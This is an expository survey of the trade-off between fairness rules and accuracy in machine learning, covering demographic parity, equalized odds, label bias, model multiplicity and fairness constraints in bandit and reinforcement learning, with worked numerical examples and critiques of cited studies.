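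In Zhao and Gordon's experiment, bringing men's and women's rates of positive predictions closer together reduced accuracy modestly. They trained one network to make the predictions and a second to guess each person's gender from the first network's internal features, and penalised the first network when the guesses were good. With a moderate penalty, the gap between the groups' rates fell from 18.9 to 3.2 percentage points, while the overall error rate rose from 15.7 to 16.6 percent. A penalty ten times as large narrowed the gap only to 2.8 points and raised the error rate to 20.1 percent. These figures come from one training method, and a better one might have closed the gap with a smaller loss of accuracy.

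### What equalized odds gives up

Demographic parity forces a predictor to make mistakes whenever base rates differ between groups, whereas equalized odds allows perfect prediction. This was one reason Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds as an alternative to demographic parity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

When prediction is imperfect, equalized odds usually lowers accuracy too. Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method leaves the trained model alone and changes only the decisions based on its score. If a lender approves everyone above some score, lowering that threshold gives loans to more of the people who would repay, but also to more of those who would default. Each group's ROC curve plots the share of repayers approved against the share of defaulters approved at every threshold. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point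 on this plot. But if the score predicts repayment better in group A than in group B, A's curve lies above B's, and the two may meet only where the lender approves everyone or nobody.

The solution is to make some decisions at random. Suppose that approving 20 percent of defaulters in each group means approving 80 percent of repayers in A but only 60 percent in B. The lender can't do better in B with this score, so the repayer rate in A has to come down to 60 percent. One way is to ignore the score for a random third of A's applicants and approve one in five of them by lottery. Two-thirds of 80 percent plus one-third of 20 percent is 60 percent, and the share of defaulters who get loans is still 20 percent. Hardt and colleagues use a neater version with two thresholds in each group. The lender approves everyone above the upper threshold, rejects everyone below the lower one, and decides by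 lottery for everyone in between.

Equalized odds gives up accuracy in the groups that the score predicts well, because at each false positive rate, every group gets the true positive rate of the worst-predicted group. Hardt and colleagues proved that no other way of satisfying equalized odds performs better than post-processing if the original score is the true probability given all the recorded features. If the score is close to that probability, the result of post-processing is close to the best possible.

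"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" illustrates its method with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering Asian, black, Hispanic and white borrowers. Its hypothetical lender makes money on people who are at least 82 percent likely to repay, so lending to someone who defaults costs about 4.6 times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
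|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One score threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity is a weaker form of equalized odds. It requires only that the lender approve the same share of people who would repay in each group, which it can do with one threshold per group and no lottery.

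Separate credit-score thresholds for different groups earn slightly more than a single one here, because borrowers with the same score defaulted at somewhat different rates depending on their group. A single threshold on risk therefore corresponds to several on the score. This is consistent with the result about judges, which concerns thresholds on risk.

Dai and Xiao cite Hardt and colleagues as showing that equalized odds and equal opportunity can be met with "negligible loss in overall accuracy". The credit study measured profit rather than accuracy, but its losses of 20 and 7 percent are not negligible. The study may also exaggerate how much the rules usually differ. Hardt and colleagues counted people as defaulting if they fell 90 days behind on any account, a broad definition they chose because it made the contrast between equalized odds and equal opportunity clearer.

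Dai and Xiao have better support for their argument that rules about error rates tend to reduce accuracy less than demographic parity does. The lender can also reduce the accuracy lost to equalized odds by finding features that better predict repayment in the worst-predicted group. Finding such features does not lower Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error under demographic parity.

### When the same features predict outcome and group

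Zhao and Gordon's bound depends only on base rates. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017), published in 2018 as *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, derives the loss of accuracy itself, which also depends on what can be inferred about people from the features.

Let p(x) be the probability of the positive outcome for someone with features x, and s(x) the probability that this person belongs to the sensitive group. Without a fairness rule, the best policy is to give a positive decision when p(x) > c. Under a limit on the difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions, it becomes

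p(x) − c > λ(s(x) − k),

where k is a constant and λ depends on how strict the limit is. When λ is positive, people who probably belong to the sensitive group face a higher threshold. If the features include group membership itself, s(x) is either 0 or 1, and the policy reduces to two thresholds exactly λ apart. In the example with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, λ is 0.1. It plays the same role as the Lagrange multiplier in a problem with a simple numerical limit.

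The performance lost to a fairness rule is the sum of the distances |p(x) − c| over everyone whose decision the rule changes, divided by the size of the population, with a small correction if the best policy involves lotteries. With c at 0.2, reversing the decision for someone with a probability of 0.22 adds 0.02 to the sum, while reversing it for someone at 0.7 adds 0.5. A fairness rule that affects only borderline cases therefore reduces performance only slightly.

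Demographic parity changes more clear-cut lending decisions when the features that predict repayment also predict group membership. If those features are unrelated to group membership, the lender's best policy already approves both groups at the same rate, so demographic parity does not reduce accuracy. If they strongly predict both, the lender has to reverse many clear-cut decisions.

Menon and Williamson illustrate this with a single feature, x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The outcome is positive whenever x is above 0, and a person belongs to the sensitive group whenever x is above t. If t is 0, the outcome and the group coincide, so the best unconstrained policy gives positive decisions to everyone in the sensitive group and nobody else. If t is 0.5, it gives them to everyone in the sensitive group and a third of the rest, a gap of 67 points. A fairness rule that allows a larger gap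 than that would not reduce accuracy.

In real data too, a limit on the gap between groups doesn't reduce performance if the best unconstrained policy already meets it. In Broward County, a rule allowing detention rates to differ by 22 percentage points would have had no effect on performance. Under tighter limits the loss of performance is convex, meaning that each further point cut from the gap reduces performance by at least as much as the one before. This is because a decision-maker can always toss a coin between two policies, which averages both their performance and their gaps. The Adult results fit this pattern, since most of the gap closed with little loss of performance. The loss isn't guaranteed to be convex when the rule limits the ratio of the two rates, as in the American guideline that one group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of another's.

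### Equal error rates and the harder group

A regulator might instead require a system to make mistakes equally often in each group. In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) proved a lower bound on overall error under this kind of requirement. The loss of accuracy comes from irreducible error, the mistakes that even the best rule makes because the features don't fully determine the outcome.

Suppose a share w of the population belongs to group b, where the lowest achievable error rate is m. Let e be a system's error rate in b, and let its error rate among everyone else be r times as high. If r is at most 1,

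overall error = we + (1 − w)re ≥ re ≥ rm.

When r is greater than 1, a similar argument gives (1 − w)rm. Equal error rates mean r = 1, so the overall error must be at least m.

For example, suppose two groups of equal size have irreducible error rates of 0.20 and 0.05. The best possible system has an overall error rate of 0.125. Requiring equal error rates raises it to at least 0.20, because the harder group's error rate can't fall below that. The extra errors are all in the easier group, and they don't benefit anyone in the harder group.

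The loss of accuracy is real, but it occurs in fewer cases than Than's summary that "any decision rule is either bad or unfair" suggests. If both groups have an irreducible error rate of 0.1, the best system makes mistakes equally often in each, so requiring equality doesn't reduce accuracy. Accuracy falls only if the groups' irreducible error rates differ, which the theorem doesn't assume. The bound can also be loose. In the example above, the best system has r = 0.25, so the theorem guarantees only that the overall error rate is at least 0.05, well below the true figure of 0.125.

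Than lists demographic parity and equalized odds as special cases, but the theorem doesn't cover them because it assumes that no decision rule has zero cost. For demographic parity, Than counts every positive decision as a cost, so rejecting everyone has zero cost. The assumption also fails for equalized odds, because rejecting everyone eliminates false positives and accepting everyone eliminates false negatives.

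Another of Than's theorems replaces m with the lowest error rate that a limited class of models can achieve in group b. This version is useful to developers because a richer model might remove the loss of accuracy.

Than's further claim that strict fairness can require exponentially more data doesn't follow from the proof. Than puts a minimum, c, on the denominator of the ratio of error rates to keep the ratio from exploding when the denominator is close to zero. The resulting theorem gives a worst-case expected error of at least c(1 − w)/4, however many observations the learner has. Than interprets a larger c as a stricter fairness standard that slows down learning, but c only affects how disparity is measured, not the learner's error. Setting c to 1 therefore gives a worst-case expected error of at least (1 − w)/4 for any amount of data, with or without a fairness rule. This is a version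 of the known result that no algorithm can learn every pattern from a finite sample.

The theorem in Than says that the expected ratio of error rates is at least 1/4 in the worst case. Perfect equality, a ratio of 1, satisfies this bound, so Than also does not prove that finite data make disparity unavoidable.

### Pricing a fair training distribution

Developers can also try to make a system fairer by changing how much weight each example has during training. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) quantifies the resulting loss in accuracy for boosting, a method that combines many crude rules into an accurate one. In each round, the algorithm gives more weight to the examples that the current combination gets wrong and trains a new rule on the reweighted data. The rule's edge, γ, is how far its error rate falls below one half. In AdaBoost, the classic version,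 the share of training examples that the combination gets wrong is at most exp(−2Σγ²), summing over all rounds.

Before training each new rule, Asiaee and Aryan's algorithm replaces AdaBoost's weights with the closest set that meets a fairness condition, for example that positive examples from each group have nearly the same total weight. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. A rule with edge γ on the new weights has an edge of at least γ − δ on the old ones, where δ = √(KL/2). The bound on training error becomes exp(−2Σ(γ − δ)²) if γ exceeds δ in every round.

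With an edge of 0.1 in each round, AdaBoost's bound on training error after 100 rounds is 0.135. If the KL divergence is 0.005 in each round, δ is 0.05, which halves the effective edge, so the algorithm needs 400 rounds to guarantee the same training error. By this measure, extra computation can make up for the fairness constraint as long as the effective edge stays positive.

The formula doesn't prove that this loss must occur. It compares two upper bounds, and the actual loss of edge may be much smaller than δ. The guarantee also covers only the training examples. More importantly, the fairness condition applies to the training weights, not to the finished system's decisions. Asiaee and Aryan acknowledge this and treat the effect on decisions as an empirical question. With tight enough conditions, their algorithm could narrow the gap in positive predictions on the Adult data and on a German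 credit dataset. An older method that constrains the classifier itself could achieve smaller gaps, but with a larger loss of accuracy.

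## When a fairness rule costs nothing or improves accuracy

Some studies find that a fairness rule doesn't reduce accuracy, and a few find that it improves accuracy. These findings need explaining because a rule narrows the set of models to choose from, and the best model in a smaller set can't outscore the best in the full set. There are four main explanations. The recorded labels may be wrong, so that the measured objective differs from the intended one. The unconstrained learner may have stopped before reaching its best solution. Several models may be equally accurate, with some fairer than others. Or developers may collect better data while trying to comply, which gives them more models to choose from.

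### When the labels are wrong

Suppose an employer predicts who will be good at a job using a manager's ratings of past workers as labels. Two groups each have 100 workers, 50 of whom are good at the job. The manager rated everyone in group A correctly but gave poor ratings to 20 good workers in group B, so B's recorded base rate is 0.3 instead of the true 0.5.

A perfect predictor selects 50 people from each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. Its true error rate is zero, but judged by the ratings it is wrong about 20 people in B, an error rate of 0.2 that is due entirely to mislabelling. Zhao and Gordon's bound gives the same figure, since under parity the two groups' error rates on these ratings must add up to at least 0.2.

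Without a fairness rule, what the learner does depends on the pattern of the manager's mistakes. Suppose the manager gave a poor rating to everyone in B at one branch office, and the data show who worked there. The learner can then reproduce the ratings exactly, so its measured error is zero, but its true error rate in B is 0.2. Switching to the perfect predictor would raise measured error in B by 0.2 and lower true error by the same amount.

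If the manager's mistakes were random, 30 of B's 50 good workers still have good ratings. If the features identify good workers, the learner makes the fewest measured errors by selecting all 50. It therefore finds the perfect predictor on its own, and the fairness rule has no effect.

Random mistakes mislead the learner only if they affect more than half of B's good workers. If the manager underrates 30 of the 50 good workers, selecting all 50 produces 30 measured errors, while selecting none produces 20. The learner therefore rejects everyone in B and makes 50 actual errors.

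### Recovering the right predictor

Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that equal opportunity can correct this kind of mistake. In the example, the rule requires the learner to select the same share of well-rated workers in each group. The perfect predictor complies because it selects every well-rated worker in both groups. A predictor that rejects everyone in B must now reject everyone in A too, which raises its measured errors from 20 to 70. The perfect predictor has only 30 measured errors, so the learner chooses it.

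The theorem allows for imperfect predictors and missing records. Let r be group B's share of the population, and let η be the share of people about whom even the best classifier is wrong. The records include a share β₊ of B's positives and β₋ of its negatives, and they show a share ν of those positives as negatives. Among classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity on the records, the one with the fewest recorded errors is also the most accurate on the true labels if

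(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The first condition ensures that the best classifier has fewer recorded errors than one that rejects everyone, and the second that it has fewer than one that accepts everyone. In the example with 30 underrated workers, the left-hand sides are 0.4 and 1. If B makes up at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, both conditions hold however severe the bias is, as long as some of B's positives are still recorded with the right label.

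The assumptions are strong. The best classifier must select the same share of each group and have the same error rate in both, and its errors must be random. Together, these conditions make the true base rates equal. Group A's records must be accurate. The bias in group B's records may depend on a person's true label but not on any other feature, and the learner must have unlimited data. The branch-office example violates the condition on features. A classifier that copies the manager's ratings in that example satisfies equal opportunity with no measured errors, so the rule does not correct the bias.

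In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) showed that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They also showed that the inequalities still suffice if the chance of error varies from person to person, as long as it never exceeds η and the base rates stay equal. They acknowledge that such simple models can't represent the biases in real data, which result from complex interactions over time.

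Other fairness rules may fail where equal opportunity succeeds. With 30 underrated workers, the perfect predictor selects 30 of the 80 people in B with poor ratings and none of the 50 in A. These are unequal false positive rates under equalized odds, so that rule excludes the perfect predictor. Demographic parity fails when positives are missing from B's records, because the perfect predictor then selects a smaller share of the people who remain. Parity can still work when records are mislabelled, because mislabelling doesn't change how many people a predictor selects. In the example, parity also leads the learner to the perfect predictor, so Blum and Stangl go too far in considering it inadequate for mislabelled records. The example meets Sharma and Deshpande's condition for parity, which reduces to 2rν < 1 when mislabelling is the only bias and the best classifier makes no errors. Here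 2rν is 0.6.

### Whether the correction is justified

The employer can't correct the labels from the records alone, because the records would show the same 50 good workers in A and 30 in B if the manager had judged everyone correctly. In that case, an employer who selected 50 people from each group would make 20 real mistakes in B, and the fairness rule would reduce accuracy.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, used simulated label bias to test how fairness affects accuracy. They treated the reoffending records in the COMPAS data as the truth, corrupted some of them to the disadvantage of one group, and trained classifiers on the result. In one version, they first selected cases so that the groups had equal base rates. The fairer classifiers were then less accurate when judged by the corrupted labels but more accurate when judged by the original ones. When they kept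 the groups' different base rates, enforcing demographic parity improved accuracy on the original labels only if the simulated mislabelling was severe, and otherwise reduced it.

Wick and colleagues' conclusion that the tension between fairness and accuracy is "illusive" therefore depends on the groups really being equal. They acknowledge this and leave practitioners to decide whether the assumption fits their data.

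Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, attribute the problem to the features instead of the labels. In their example, exam scores have a standard deviation of 1. Qualified applicants average 4 in both groups, but unqualified applicants average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group, so the exam separates the disadvantaged applicants less well. If half of each group is qualified, the most accurate cutoffs are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, with error rates of 2.3 and 6.7 percent. If the advantaged group's cutoff stays at 2, equal opportunity requires the same cutoff for the disadvantaged group, which raises that group's error rate to 9.1 percent.

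Dutta and colleagues proved that in such cases there is always an "ideal" distribution of scores for which the fair cutoff is also the most accurate. In the example, 2 would be the best cutoff for both groups if unqualified disadvantaged applicants averaged 0 as well. Dutta and colleagues argue that developers should measure accuracy on such ideal data. But the theorem doesn't show that any ideal distribution describes the real applicants, and one can defend almost any cutoff by imagining data for which it would be the best. Dutta and colleagues also point out that there may be several ideal distributions.

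The same caution applies to Leininger and colleagues' transformed data, where fairness and accuracy agree only when accuracy is judged by the transformed outcomes.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) discuss COMPAS and argue that rearrest data magnify racial disparities, so a fair model that predicts rearrest less accurately may predict crime no worse. But they note that nobody has reliable figures on who commits crimes, which makes it hard to show that a fair model predicts crime better.

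Independent evidence can settle some of these disputes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared arrests for violence with victims' reports, and researchers can test employers by sending them matched applications. Such evidence may also show that a correction has failed. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) cites a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampling the data to equalise base rates seemed to achieve parity, but a disparity of about 10 percent remained when they measured the result with data from an audit study.

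### Learners that stop short

Even with correct labels, a constraint can improve the result of a poor search. If a search for the maximum of 10x − x² stops early at x = 7, it reaches 21 instead of the maximum of 25. Under the limit x ≤ 4, the same search might stop at 4 and reach 24. The limit improves the result by 3, but finishing the search without it would improve the result by 4.

A fairness rule may also improve accuracy when a flexible model learns from a small dataset. Such a model can pick up accidents of the sample, including chance differences between groups, and make worse predictions about new people. Wick and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion by Berk and colleagues that a fairness rule may help by keeping the model simpler. This is plausible, but developers should try other ways of simplifying the model before crediting the fairness rule with the gain, because a better-trained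 unconstrained model might be more accurate than the fair one.

### Equally accurate models

Suppose groups A and B have the same number of qualified applicants, and the two most accurate hiring models are each wrong about 10 of 100 applicants. The first model wrongly rejects two people from A and eight from B, while the second wrongly rejects five from each. A rule requiring equal false negative rates excludes the first model but allows the second, so accuracy stays at 90 percent.

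Researchers use the term model multiplicity when models perform about equally well but differ in another property, such as fairness. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) defines it with two tolerances. Two models must differ by no more than the first tolerance on every performance measure, and by more than the second on some other property. "Equally accurate" therefore usually means "nearly as accurate", and a small loss of accuracy may fall within the first tolerance.

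Emily Black and colleagues write, in a legal article quoted by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, that there are "almost always multiple possible models with equivalent accuracy". *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a proposal based on this idea. Organisations would have a duty to search for less discriminatory models that perform as well as one they already consider good enough to use.

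Such a search can't always succeed. If Zhao and Gordon's floor is higher than the sum of the two groups' error rates under the most accurate model, no equally accurate model satisfies demographic parity. Multiplicity also tends to shrink as data improve. A decision-maker who knew everyone's exact probability of repaying would have one best decision for each applicant, except those exactly at the threshold.

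Another drawback of choosing freely among models is that two equally accurate models can classify the same person differently, which average accuracy doesn't show. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) reports a search that found many less discriminatory models with comparable performance, and examines how often they disagree about the same person. If 5 of 10 models misclassify a defendant, 25 of the 45 pairs of models disagree about that defendant, so whether the defendant counts as high risk can depend on which model is chosen.

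Early evidence that fairness can be nearly free in practice came from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four settings in which an organisation could help only a limited number of cases:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
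- housing inspections in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out of school in El Salvador
- a hypothetical scheme to help 1,000 school projects at risk of missing their crowdfunding targets.

Rodolfa and colleagues wanted each group to have the same recall, the share of cases in need that the programme selects. They set a separate score threshold for each group while keeping the total number of selections fixed. To see whether the thresholds would work in future, they chose them on one period's data and tested them on a later period's.

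Before the adjustment, one group's recall was higher than the other's by anywhere from 50 percent (in the jail programme) to 250 percent (in the schools). The adjustment greatly reduced these gaps and changed precision, the share of selected cases that were in need, by no more than one percentage point in any setting. In an initial experiment with the jail data, every unadjusted model had a substantial gap, so picking the fairest of the accurate models would not have been enough.

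This is probably because many different lists of 500 people are almost equally good. When a programme has few places, people just above and just below the threshold have similar chances of needing help, so swapping them barely lowers precision. Rodolfa and colleagues expected larger losses in programmes with more places, or where the features predict need much less accurately for one group. But when they varied the size of the jail programme, precision was still nearly identical with and without the adjustment.

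These results are good evidence for equal recall in programmes that hand out scarce help. They are less informative about demographic parity, which can force a decision-maker to reverse clear-cut decisions.

### Better data

A developer who must meet a fairness rule may look for features that better predict outcomes in the worst-predicted group. Dutta and colleagues proved that a new feature makes positives and negatives in a group easier to separate if and only if it carries information about the outcome that the existing features lack.

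In the exam example, suppose disadvantaged applicants take a second, independent test, on which unqualified applicants average 1 and qualified ones average 2, again with a standard deviation of 1. The second test lowers the group's error rate from 9.1 to 7.3 percent under equal opportunity, and from 6.7 to 5.7 percent without the rule. The rule therefore adds 1.6 percentage points of error instead of 2.4. If the second test were more informative, a fair model that used it could be more accurate than an unconstrained model that didn't, even though the rule would still add some error.

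Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, found that better data brought large gains in both accuracy and fairness in American property taxes. Counties estimate what each home is worth and tax the owner in proportion. Owners of cheaper homes tend to pay too much, mainly because assessors have little information and their estimates end up too close to the local average. If an assessor valued every home in a county at $200,000, the owner of a $100,000 home would pay tax on twice its value and the owner of a $300,000 home on two-thirds.

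Smith and colleagues used data on 26 million sales to build simple models for 2,059 counties, then gave the models more information about each property. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. The researchers also added public census data to existing assessments in 1,619 counties. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of these counties. Both improved in 229, while in the other nine one improved and the other worsened.

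This study tested new data rather than a fairness rule. The results show that current assessments are far enough from the best possible ones for accuracy and fairness to improve together. Smith and colleagues accept that trade-offs may be more common where assessments are already close to the best possible. An assessor who cared only about accuracy would want the same data, so the results don't show that a rule against unfair assessments could be adopted without losing accuracy.

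Their definition of fairness also makes it easier for fairness and accuracy to agree. A perfectly accurate assessment is perfectly fair by this definition, while a perfect predictor violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ between groups. But making assessments more accurate doesn't always make them fairer. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but they mostly lower the taxes of people with expensive homes.

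### Separating the rule from other changes

Researchers can also overstate how much a fairness rule reduces accuracy if they change something else at the same time. Narla applied a standard tool that sets a separate decision threshold for each group in eight evaluations, ranging from criminal justice to farm lending. In one, three types of model predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. Demographic parity narrowed the gap between racial groups by 96 to 97 percent for all three, but the accuracy loss varied widely.

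| Model | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.159 |
| Logistic regression | 0.148 |
| Random forest | 0.010 |

Narla explains that the tool changed the objective as well as applying a fairness rule. The original models used a standard threshold, whereas the tool chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy among people who pass and the accuracy among people who fail. The loss of accuracy from the fairness rule may therefore depend less on the type of model than it appears to in the table.

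That change alone can greatly reduce accuracy. If 90 percent of students pass, predicting that everyone passes gives 90 percent accuracy but only 50 percent balanced accuracy. A model that is right about 75 percent of those who pass and 75 percent of those who fail scores 75 percent on both measures. Switching from the first model to the second lowers ordinary accuracy by 15 points without any fairness rule. The study had no model that maximised balanced accuracy without the parity rule, so Narla could not isolate the effect of parity on accuracy.

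The random forest's small loss may also be partly due to the method. Narla chose the thresholds on the same records used to train the models, and random forests fitted their training records almost perfectly in two of the other evaluations, so the thresholds may not suit new people.

The tool sometimes widened the gap when a model was already close to parity. This happened in three of the four cases where the gap started below 0.05. For one model of farm loans, the gap grew from 0.009 to 0.031. A rule that a model already meets does not reduce the model's performance, but a procedure for enforcing the rule can still change the model's decisions, so developers should measure the gap before they adjust anything.

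## Fairness required at every step of learning

If a bank's lending system treats people unfairly while it is learning, the fairness of the finished system does not help them. A fairness rule can therefore apply to every decision the system makes as it learns, as can a safety limit or a requirement to keep up with an existing system. In *Fairness in Learning*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) proposed such a rule for bandit problems and proved that it can substantially reduce performance during learning, even though the best policy already satisfies it.

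Each of the k arms can represent a group of loan applicants who look alike to the bank, with the arm's average payout representing the group's quality. The learner may give one arm a higher chance of being chosen than another only if its true average payout is higher. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number the designer sets, this must hold for every pair of arms in every round.

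A learner that knew each arm's average reward could follow the rule without losing any reward, by choosing evenly among the best arms. But the rule depends on the true averages, and a real learner has only estimates, so it has to choose evenly between two arms until it is nearly certain which is better.

The standard upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm breaks this rule. For each arm, it keeps a confidence interval, a range that almost certainly contains the arm's average reward, and it plays the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. An arm can rank first because it gives high rewards or because the learner has little data on it, which makes its interval wide. Favoring uncertain arms makes exploration efficient, but it also leads the learner to pick worse arms over better ones.

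### Chained confidence intervals

Joseph and colleagues' algorithm, FairBandits, uses similar intervals more cautiously. In each round it takes four steps:

1. Find the arm whose interval has the highest upper end.
2. Link any two arms whose intervals overlap, and keep every arm that connects to the top arm through a chain of links.
3. Drop all other arms for good.
4. Play one of the remaining arms at random, with equal chances, and use the payout to update its interval.

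Suppose the intervals are 0.60 to 0.80 for arm A, 0.50 to 0.65 for B, 0.35 to 0.52 for C and 0.10 to 0.30 for D. The learner can be confident that A is better than C. But A and B might be equal, so it must play them with the same probability, and the same is true of B and C. The learner therefore plays A, B and C a third of the time each. It can drop D, whose interval lies below all the others.

These chains make the algorithm slow. After t rounds, each remaining arm has had about t/k plays, so its interval has a width of about √(k/t). A chain of k arms can stretch over k such widths, so the worst remaining arm's mean reward may be about k√(k/t) below the best arm's. Adding this up over T rounds gives a regret of about √(k³T), ignoring constants and logarithms. That is k times the √(kT) that good unconstrained algorithms achieve. The guarantee also becomes useful only after about k³ rounds,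 compared with about k for UCB, so with 100 arms it takes a million rounds instead of 100.

### Why no fair learner is faster

Joseph and colleagues proved that no fair algorithm can avoid this delay. In their hard case, the average of arm i is either 1/3 + i/(3k) or 1/3 + (i + 1)/(3k), with equal probability. The higher value for one arm is the lower value for the next, so any two neighbouring arms have a one-in-four chance of having equal averages.

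The two possible values for an arm differ by only 1/(3k), and telling them apart takes on the order of k² plays of that arm. Until the learner has that many, any two neighbouring arms might still be equal in value, so it must give all k arms the same chance. Each arm is then played about once every k rounds, so reaching k² plays takes about k³ rounds. During those rounds, the learner's average reward is about 1/2 per round, while the best arm's is at least 2/3.

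The bound also grows with log(1/δ), so requiring more certainty lengthens the wait. The bound holds even under a weaker rule that protects only arms with exactly equal averages.

### Learning that "knows what it knows"

Now suppose that each round brings one applicant from each group, and that each group has its own unknown function from an applicant's recorded features to expected payout. Joseph and colleagues showed that how hard it is to learn fairly then depends on how hard "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning is. For each case, a KWIK learner must either predict the value to within a small error ε or answer "I don't know", after which it sees an outcome. The KWIK bound is the maximum number of times it answers "I don't know".

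To turn a KWIK learner into a fair one, the system runs a copy for each group. If any copy outputs "I don't know", the system picks among all applicants with equal probability. Otherwise it puts an interval around each prediction and chains the intervals as before.

The conversion also works in reverse. To estimate an applicant's value, we pair the applicant with a dummy option and check which one a fair learner would favour if the dummy were worth 0, ε, 2ε and so on up to 1. A fair learner favours the applicant only if the applicant is worth more, so the point where its preference switches reveals the applicant's value. If it would choose evenly at two or more of these levels, we answer "I don't know". The two options can't be equally good at more than one level, so choosing evenly at several adds regret. A fair learner with low regret can therefore produce few such answers.

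When payouts are linear in d features, KWIK learning is manageable, and the regret of a fair learner is polynomial in k and d. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) improved this bound to about dk²√T.

For other functions, the gap is exponential. Suppose people repay exactly when they have every feature on an unknown list, such as a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default. An ordinary learner can start by assuming that all d recorded features are on the list, and cross off any feature that someone who repaid lacks. It lends to applicants who have every feature it hasn't crossed off, and picks at random if there are none. Each correction removes at least one feature, so its regret is at most of order k²d. But the learner unfairly favours these applicants over others who would also repay but lack a feature it hasn't yet crossed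 off.

A fair learner's regret in this problem is of order 2^d in the worst case. Suppose that applicants with the fewest features arrive first and that nobody has repaid yet. The next applicant may have exactly the features on the list. No earlier applicant had all of them, so the earlier defaults are no evidence against this one. With 20 features and two groups, the regret is about a million for the fair learner and 80 without the fairness requirement, ignoring constants.

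### A chain of thirty states

In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the learner's situation, or state, and so affects later rewards. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) therefore defined an action's quality as its long-term value, the expected total of present and future rewards if the learner acts as well as possible afterwards. In this total, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The learner may favour one action over another only if the first has a higher long-term value.

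The hard case is a chain of n states with k actions in each. One action moves the learner to the next state, and the other k − 1 send it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. If the last state gives 0.5, all actions are equally good in every state, and a fair learner must always choose among them with equal probability. The learner can't rule this out before it reaches the last state, so it must choose that way until then.

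With n states and k actions, the learner has to pick the right action n − 1 times in a row by chance to reach the end, which takes on the order of k^n steps. With 30 states and two actions, the average is 2^30 − 2 steps, just over a billion. A learner without the fairness rule could try each unfamiliar action once, remember where it led, and reach the end within 500 steps.

### Two ways to relax the rule

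Jabbari and colleagues first tried letting the chance of choosing a worse action exceed that of choosing a better one by up to α. This reduces the number of steps, but it is still exponential in n, of order (k/(1 + kα))^n. With α = 0.1, the billion steps become about 4.5 million.

Under their second relaxation, the learner must not favour an action over another whose long-term value is more than α higher, but it may treat actions closer in value as it likes. Under this rule, their algorithm Fair-E³ gets close to the best policy in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states. From an unfamiliar state, it takes random sequences of actions until it can estimate the value of each action there. It then plans its route through familiar states, using only actions that appear close to the best.

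The number of steps still grows like k^(1/(1−γ)), where k is the number of actions and 1/(1−γ) is the horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter. With two actions, this factor is about 1,000 for a horizon of 10 steps and about 10^30 for a horizon of 100. It grows this fast because the random sequences have to be about as long as the horizon, and a particular sequence of H actions comes up on average only once in k^H attempts.

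Jabbari and colleagues state that no algorithm can avoid this exponential dependence on the horizon. Their proof reuses the same chain, but that chain doesn't support the claim, because moving forward is never the worse choice there. Under the relaxed rule, a learner that has found the forward action may therefore keep taking it. The claim does hold on a slightly different chain, where the reward is 0.5 in the first state, 0 in the middle states and either 0 or 1 in the last. Turning back is clearly better if the last reward is 0, and going on is clearly better if it is 1 and near enough. The learner must therefore choose between the two actions with equal probability until it learns the last reward.

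### When evidence is easy to collect

In all these examples the best policy is fair, but performance suffers because the learner is not allowed to act on partial evidence. How much it suffers depends on how quickly the learner can gather conclusive evidence while choosing evenly.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, required Joseph and colleagues' rule to hold in every round for every possible context, or set of features. They studied a favourable case in which contexts arrive at random, near-ties between options are rare, and each option is clearly the best in some share of contexts. The learner can therefore keep collecting data on every option without breaking the rule. With linear payouts, the lowest achievable worst-case regret rises only from order log T to order log² T.

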